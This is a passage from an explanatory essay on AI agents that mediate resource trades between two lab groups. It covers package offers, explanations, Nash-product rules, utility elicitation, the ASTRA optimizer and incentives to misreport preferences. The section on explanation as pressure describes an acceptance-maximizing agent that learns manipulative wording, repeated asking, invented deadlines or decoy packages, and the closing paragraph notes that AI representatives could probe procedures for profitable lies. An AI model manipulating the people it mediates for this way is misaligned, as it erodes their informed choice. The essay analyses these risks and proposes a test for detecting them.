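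Asking the heads to pick a favorite would work less well, because A would pick 76/56 and B would pick 56/76, creating a new disagreement. Having them mark every acceptable package avoids this if they are honest, but a head who marks only their own favorite might get it. If both do this, they end up with the even split, provided they have signed it.

The list could also make the full trade more appealing through the compromise effect, because the trade sits between two packages that each favor a different group. But when the outer deals were very lopsided, some of Galeotti's pairs reached no agreement.

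A series of package offers can also help people who don't trust each other. Yao and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that negotiators who more often made offers covering several issues reached higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information they shared directly. In a second study of senior managers, low-trust negotiators used such offers more than high-trust ones. They argue that negotiators can infer each other's priorities from a pattern of concessions, without anyone having to state them.

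This worked best for people who considered each package as a whole instead of issue by issue. The microscope agent already proposes whole packages, but its users don't make offers to each other, so the agent would have to tell them what they might have learned by doing so.

### Explaining the gain

An explanation could give A's head a reason to accept the full trade, and the head could check that reason without trusting the agent. The group would give up five technician days, worth 15 points by its own ratings, and receive five microscope days, worth 35, for a gain of 20 points. If the ratings are wrong, the head can correct them and the agent can search again.

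The agent could add, with B's permission, that B values the days the opposite way and would also gain 20 points. In the earlier example of heads who disliked an apparent advantage, this information raised the chance of mutual acceptance from about 20% to 47.6%. It might help less with a head who takes B's enthusiasm as a warning, because why B is enthusiastic matters more to that head than how enthusiastic B is. Knowing that B's experiments depend mainly on the technician would explain why B is so willing to give up microscope time.

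There is little direct evidence on how well such explanations work, and Johnson and Gratch didn't test the ones they proposed. In the INSPIRE data, people who had sent more offers with messages were more likely to try to improve their deal (p = 0.001), while the total number of messages and their average length made no difference. Cray and Kersten suggest encouraging or even requiring people to support their offers with arguments. But people who made more offers were also more likely to continue, and they had more chances to attach a message, so the messages themselves may have had no effect.

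An explanation may also fail because the person receiving it distrusts its source. Kersten and Mallory point out that a person who distrusts computers may still agree to negotiate through one, and feel the distrust again only when the system proposes a different deal after a difficult negotiation. More detail about the system's calculations might not help such a person, but a calculation they can redo by hand has a better chance of helping.

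### When explanation becomes pressure

Korhonen, Phillips, Teich and Wallenius had suggested that an expert or other third party could design incentives to move reluctant negotiators to a better deal. Kersten and Mallory replied that they wanted negotiation software only to help people compare options and to show them their own inconsistencies, without steering them to a particular solution.

Explaining the full trade can meet this standard. If A's head rates a microscope day at 7 points and a technician day at 3 but refuses to exchange technician days for microscope days, the agent can point out that the refusal doesn't fit the ratings. The head can resolve the conflict by accepting the trade or by changing the ratings, and the agent should treat both as useful answers. The agent should also mention the trade's disadvantages, such as leaving A with no technician days.

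The explanation becomes pressure when it makes refusing harder or more tiring without telling the head anything new about the deal. Repeating the question is enough to do this. If the two heads gave a fresh answer each time, with a 47.6% chance that both say yes, an agent that asked up to five times would get agreement 96% of the time. Telling B that A was the one who refused, or inventing a deadline, would also be pressure. A list of packages can be misused in the same way, for example by adding 100/0 and 0/100 to the real options of 76/56 and 56/76 just to make 70/70 look moderate.

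An agent might learn these methods without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer lets it choose the wording of its explanations to maximize predicted acceptance. If some wording adds 0.5 to each head's score, the chance that both accept the full trade rises from 47.6% to 61.8%. The acceptance log would look the same whether the wording corrected a mistake about B's priorities or made the heads afraid to refuse.

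A developer could tell the two apart in a trial with hypothetical deals, where the agent uses the same kind of wording to explain both the full trade and its reverse, a bad trade worth only 30 points to each group. A good explanation should make people more willing to accept the full trade and less willing to accept the reverse, because it helps them see what each is worth. Wording that adds 0.5 to the score of any package makes people more likely to accept both, and raises acceptance of the reverse from 9.6% to 18.1%. If an agent's explanations make people more likely to accept a deal that harms them, its success with good deals is not evidence that people understood those deals.

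## Can the agent search over explicit models of what each side values?

An acceptance log doesn't record what each package is worth to each group, but the agent can ask. From the answers, it can build an explicit utility model for each group, which is a stated function that gives the group's points for any package. The method has five steps:

1. Ask each side about its priorities.
2. Fit a utility function to the answers.
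3. Compute which packages are efficient.
4. Choose among them by a rule that both sides know in advance.
5. Use the acceptance model only to decide between packages that the rule rates about equally, or to decide when to make the offer.

If the utility models are right, predicted acceptance can no longer lead the agent to a dominated package.

### Asking people what they want

One way to learn people's priorities is to have them divide a fixed number of points among the issues. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, people playing a seller divided 100 points among four issues, such as avoiding a refund and getting a bad review removed. Their score for a deal was the sum of each issue's points multiplied by how well they did on that issue, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

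These answers weren't very stable. When the sellers ranked their priorities again after the dispute, the average correlation with their earlier ranking was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order both times. Some sellers may have changed their minds for good reasons during the dispute. Even so, a deal that is efficient by the priorities someone stated beforehand may not be efficient by the ones they state afterward.

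An interview can be easier for people than a form, but it can change what they want. The language-model interviewer in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* talked with each person for 8 to 10 minutes, and its estimates improved as the conversation went on. Afterwards, people rated the issues in the dispute 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while people who had talked with a human mediator rated them 0.36 points less important. The interviewer often affirmed what people told it, which may have hardened their positions.

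The agent can also ask people to compare packages, so they don't have to assign numbers to what they value. Suppose A's head would give up two technician days for one microscope day, but not three. A microscope day is then worth between two and three technician days to A. If the two ratings must add up to 10, the microscope rating is between 6.7 and 7.5, close to the true value of 7.

### When the value of one thing depends on another

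The formula for A's points, 7m + 3t, is additive, so a microscope day is worth 7 points however many technician days A has. This would be wrong if A needed the technician to run the microscope. Suppose each microscope day paired with a technician day earns a group 5 extra points. The even split gives each group five such pairs, so it is worth 50 + 25 = 75 points to each. The full trade gives neither group any pairs, so it is still worth 70 points to each.

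The even split is now efficient and dominates the full trade. An agent with an additive model would propose the full trade and could describe it as a gain of 20 points each. A group that refused the trade because it looked lopsided would be right, and an acceptance model trained on such refusals would lead to a better proposal than the utility model would.

The agent can detect the problem by asking about a change to a whole package. For example, it could ask A's head whether, starting from the even split, they would give up one technician day for one more microscope day. Under the additive model, A would gain 4 points from the swap. But the swap also breaks up a pair, so A would actually lose a point, and the head should say no.

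Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, add a term to the model for each group of issues that affect one another. This makes the model more realistic but harder to fit. With 100 yes/no issues, an additive model has 100 weights, and including every pair of issues adds another 4,950. Nobody will answer enough questions to estimate that many weights, so a developer has to guess which interactions matter.

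### Finding the efficient packages

With 121 packages, the agent can score all of them. It sorts them by A's points, from highest to lowest, breaking ties in favor of the package that gives B more points. It then goes down the list and keeps each package that gives B more than any package before it. This leaves the 21 efficient packages.

If the models are additive and the groups can divide the days into fractions, the agent can use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a weighted sum within limits. It could maximize w × A's points + (1 − w) × B's points. The result is the full trade for any w between 0.3 and 0.7. A gets everything if w is above 0.7, and B gets everything if w is below 0.3. Changing w therefore finds only the corners of the frontier. To find the packages in between, the agent can maximize A's points while requiring a minimum number for B. If that minimum is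 56, it finds the package worth 76 points to A and 56 to B.

Interactions between issues make the search much harder because the agent can no longer settle each issue separately. Robu and Klein look for clusters of issues that are connected through only a few others. Suppose there are 21 yes/no issues, with one issue linking two clusters of ten. Checking every combination takes 2²¹ = 2,097,152 evaluations. But if the agent solves the two clusters separately for each value of the linking issue, it needs only 2 × (2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰) = 4,096. For 100 issues in five clusters of 20 with six linking issues, the number falls from about 10³⁰ to about 335 million. The method helps little when almost every issue affects every other.

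### Choosing one efficient package

The frontier includes packages that give one group everything, so the agent still needs a rule for dividing the gains. A common choice is to maximize the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. With fallbacks of 0, the full trade scores 70 × 70 = 4,900, the package worth 76 to one side and 56 to the other scores 4,256, the even split scores 2,500, and giving A everything scores 0.

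As long as both sides gain something, the product rises with each side's points, so the package with the highest product is efficient. Tripling all of B's points changed which package had the highest joint value, but it doesn't change how packages rank by product.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects that this rule doesn't behave like a rational decision maker. Suppose the only possible outcomes are 100/0 and 0/100. Each has a product of 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each side 50 points on average, for a product of 2,500. The rule therefore prefers the coin toss to either outcome, while someone who maximizes expected utility would toss a coin only if both outcomes were equally good. The objection seems weak for a mediator, who has good reason to toss the coin because it gives both people the same chance.

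The acceptance model can then be limited to choosing among efficient packages whose Nash product is close to the highest. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 10% below the highest. Only 73/63, 70/70 and 63/73 qualify. With the original weight of 2 on evenness, both groups accept 73/63 with probability 50.7% and the full trade with probability 47.6%, so the agent proposes 73/63 or its mirror image. The 10% limit controls how far the agent can depart from maximizing the Nash product to win acceptance.

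People may still find a calculated division unfair. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, asked people to judge divisions made by algorithms with mathematical guarantees of fairness. About a third considered the result less than fair. Some had ideas of fairness that the algorithm left out, such as being generous to a friend, and some had trouble turning their preferences into numbers. In a second experiment, people rated the algorithm's divisions as less fair than those that groups reached by discussion. If the heads feel the same way, a short discussion of the agent's proposal may matter as much as the calculation.

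### What happened when researchers added an optimizer

ASTRA, the bargaining agent that Kwon and colleagues built around a language model, follows most of these steps, although it works for one side. It asks its partner about priorities and then uses linear programming to maximize

own points + (1 − λ) × partner's points

with a cap on its own points. Setting λ at 0 counts both sides equally, and setting it at 1 ignores the partner. The agent picks λ according to how generous the partner has been, solves the problem many times with slightly different settings, and keeps the best candidates. It then chooses among these by tactical fit and predicted acceptance.

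Kwon and colleagues tested ASTRA in a negotiation over camping supplies, against a partner that was also a language model. The table compares ASTRA with the same agent without the optimization framework and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize its own score. Each joint score is the sum of the two sides' reported averages.

| Agent | Own score per agreement | Joint score per agreement | Ended without a deal | Joint score, all negotiations |
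|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 24.3 | 38.8 | 16% | 34.2 |
| Without the framework | 20.8 | 37.6 | 4% | 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.9 | 37.9 | 0% | 37.9 |

ASTRA got better deals for itself, and the deals it reached were worth slightly more to the two sides combined. But it walked away more often when its partner wouldn't concede, so the combined result was lower counting the failed negotiations. An optimizer finds packages that score well on whatever goal it is given, and ASTRA's goal was a high score for its own side.

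In another test, closer to the case of the microscope agent, they varied how much weight ASTRA gave to predicted acceptance when choosing among the optimizer's candidates. With no weight on acceptance, 31% of negotiations ended without a deal, and the joint score over all negotiations averaged 30.4. When ASTRA chose by acceptance alone, only 3% ended without a deal, and the average rose to 37.1, the highest of the six settings. The joint score per agreement fell only slightly, from 38.9 to 37.9.

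Choosing by acceptance therefore did little harm when an optimizer had already removed most of the bad packages. However, three quarters of ASTRA's acceptance estimate came from how many points the partner would get, so it would not particularly favor even splits. Choosing by an estimate learned from people's answers might have done more harm.

A solver can still return an inefficient deal if the developer states the problem badly. Suppose an agent working for group A uses ASTRA's formula with λ at 1 and a cap of 50 points. The even split is the only whole-day package worth exactly 50 points to A, so the solver returns it even though it is dominated. To fix this, the agent could search again for the package that is best for B among those worth at least 50 to A. It would find one worth 56 to A and 76 to B, which is better for both.

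In *What to Bid and When to Stop*, Baarslag (2014) recommends dividing a negotiating program into a bidding strategy, a model of the opponent and a rule for accepting offers. A developer can then replace the opponent model alone and see whether the results improve. The comparison in the table removes the whole framework at once, so we can't tell how much ASTRA gained from knowing its partner's priorities and how much from bargaining harder.

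More recent experiments have compared language models with optimizers instead of combining them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* describes a tournament in which nine language models negotiated freight prices against two especially strong programs. One chose the price with the best expected result, and the other imitated a stronger program. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. But the largest model had 72 billion parameters, and the negotiations covered only price, so there were no mutually beneficial trades to find.

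Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, used a problem much like the microscope example. Two agents divided two goods, 100 units of each, and each agent valued a different good twice as much as the other good. An even split achieves 75% of the maximum joint value. When two small language models negotiated freely, their deals averaged 75% and 76%. Requiring them to make offers in a fixed format raised these averages to 76% and 84%. A program that knew both sides' values would find the best division immediately, but the agents had instructions to keep their values private.

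Information alone may not be enough either. The AI mediators in the buyer-seller disputes could see both sides' priorities, yet the increase in people's joint gains was only marginally significant. These mediators had no optimizer, so a natural next experiment would be to add one.

### What if the agent has the priorities wrong?

Suppose the agent wrongly estimates that A cares more about the technician and B about the microscope. It then proposes the reverse of the full trade, which is worth 30 points to each group. The even split gives 50 points to any group whose two ratings add up to 10, so it doesn't depend on the agent's estimates.

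Let q be the probability that the agent has the priorities the right way round. The trade it proposes is then worth, on average,

70q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 40q

points to each group. This is more than 50 only if q is above one half. A group that can't afford a month with only 30 points may want the agent to be right much more often than that. So people have a sound reason to be cautious about unfamiliar packages, and a head who prefers the even split may simply doubt the agent's estimates.

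Mistakes should bring q below one half only if they are systematic, because an agent with noisy but unbiased estimates will still get the order right more often than not. Language models tend to make one such mistake by projecting one side's priorities onto the other.

The agent can also be right about one group and wrong about the other. If it is right about each with probability 80%, and its mistakes are independent, both groups gain from the trade 64% of the time and both lose 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% of cases, one group gets 70 points and the other gets 30, so the trade helps one at the other's expense. Each group still averages 62 points.

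The full trade depends only on the order of each group's priorities. Ratings of 6 and 4 lead to the same proposal as ratings of 9 and 1, so the agent can remove most of the risk by asking each head whether they would swap a technician day for a microscope day. It could also suggest a small trial of one swap from the even split, which gives each group 54 points if the agent is right about their priorities and 46 if it is wrong. After a month, the heads would know whether the agent was right.

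An agent can also learn from refusals. ASTRA re-estimates its partner's priorities when the partner asks for something that, by ASTRA's estimates, is worth less to the partner than what ASTRA has already offered. The microscope agent could do the same when a head turns down a package that scores well above the current agreement in the model.

### How lying about priorities can pay

If the agent relies on what people say they want, they have a reason to misstate it. Suppose B reports its ratings honestly, but A claims that a microscope day is worth 4 points and a technician day 6, when they are really worth 7 and 3. The agent then calculates that A gets only 40 points from the full trade, so it adds two technician days to A's share to raise the Nash product. By A's true ratings, A gets 76 points instead of 70, and B gets 56.

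A gains by overstating how much it wants the technician, the resource it cares less about. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which someone willing to give ten oranges for one apple pretends to like apples less in order to give only five. A could also rate the resources honestly but lie about its fallback. If it claimed that it would get 60 points without a deal, the agent would propose a package worth 79 to A and 49 to B.

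Group B can tell the same lie about the ratings as A, with the roles reversed. The table shows each group's real points, with A's first.

| | B is honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | 70/70 | 56/76 |
| **A lies** | 76/56 | 30/30 |

If both lie, the agent infers that A mainly wants the technician and B mainly wants the microscope, so it proposes the reverse of the full trade. Assuming the groups accept whatever the agent proposes, A gains 6 points by lying when B is honest and loses 26 when B lies too. Lying therefore raises A's expected score only if A is more than 81% sure that B will be honest.

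Signing the even split first protects both groups from the worst result, because they can refuse the reversed trade and keep 50 points each. But it also makes lying more tempting, because A now loses only 6 points when both lie. A therefore needs to be only 50% sure that B is honest for lying to be worthwhile.

Methods that don't use the Nash product can share this weakness. Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018), in *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, prove that, under their assumptions, at least one side can gain by misstating its preferences in any two-party method that always picks an efficient deal. If the method treats both sides alike, either side can. The proof covers issues that can be divided continuously and methods that involve no chance. It also assumes the side misstating its preferences knows what the other side wants.

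That knowledge matters in the microscope example. Suppose B values both resources equally, at 5 points a day, and reports this honestly. If A tells the same lie as before, the agent gives A all the technician days and no microscope days, which is worth 30 points to A instead of the 70 it would have received by being honest. A head who isn't sure of the other group's priorities should therefore be reluctant to lie, and the agent should not reveal one group's ratings before the other has reported its own.

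Barzanti and Mastroleo also consider whether lying makes the final deal inefficient. With the Nash product, a side that may report any utility function can get the deal it wants without leaving the true frontier. But if the method restricts the kind of function people may report, as many programs do, lying can lead to deals that are dominated under the sides' true utilities. Asking for two ratings that add up to 10 is such a restriction. A's lie alone still led to an efficient deal, but the dominated deal appeared when both groups lied.

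### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A better procedure might make honesty the best policy, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that there are limits to this. They considered one seller with one item and one possible buyer. Each knows only what the item is worth to them, and both care only about their expected gain in money. The two values are independent and come from known continuous ranges that overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether the item should change hands. Under these assumptions, no procedure can have all four of the following properties:

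- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part, whatever the item is worth to them.
- The procedure needs no money from outside.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 dollars. The best procedure with the last three properties makes the trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. It misses many small gains but achieves about 84% of the total possible gain on average.

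The theorem doesn't apply directly to groups A and B, who divide two resources and pay each other nothing. Its assumptions fail too if everyone knows that the buyer values the item more. A fixed price between the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values is then efficient and gives neither side a reason to lie. The assumptions also fail if an outside party pays for honesty. The department that owns the microscope could in principle do this, although the payments might exceed the value of the trade.

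Negotiators may not recognize when honesty is their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by misstating their true value. One language model bid its true value in all 30 of its winning bids, and another did so in only one of 30. The item went to the bidder who valued it most every time, so the result alone would not have revealed the difference.

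AI representatives may also be better than people at finding lies that benefit their side. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that language-model agents may exploit weaknesses in a procedure that people would rarely notice. The head of a laboratory might never think to claim to care more about the technician, but an AI agent told to maximize A's points could test every pair of ratings before reporting one.
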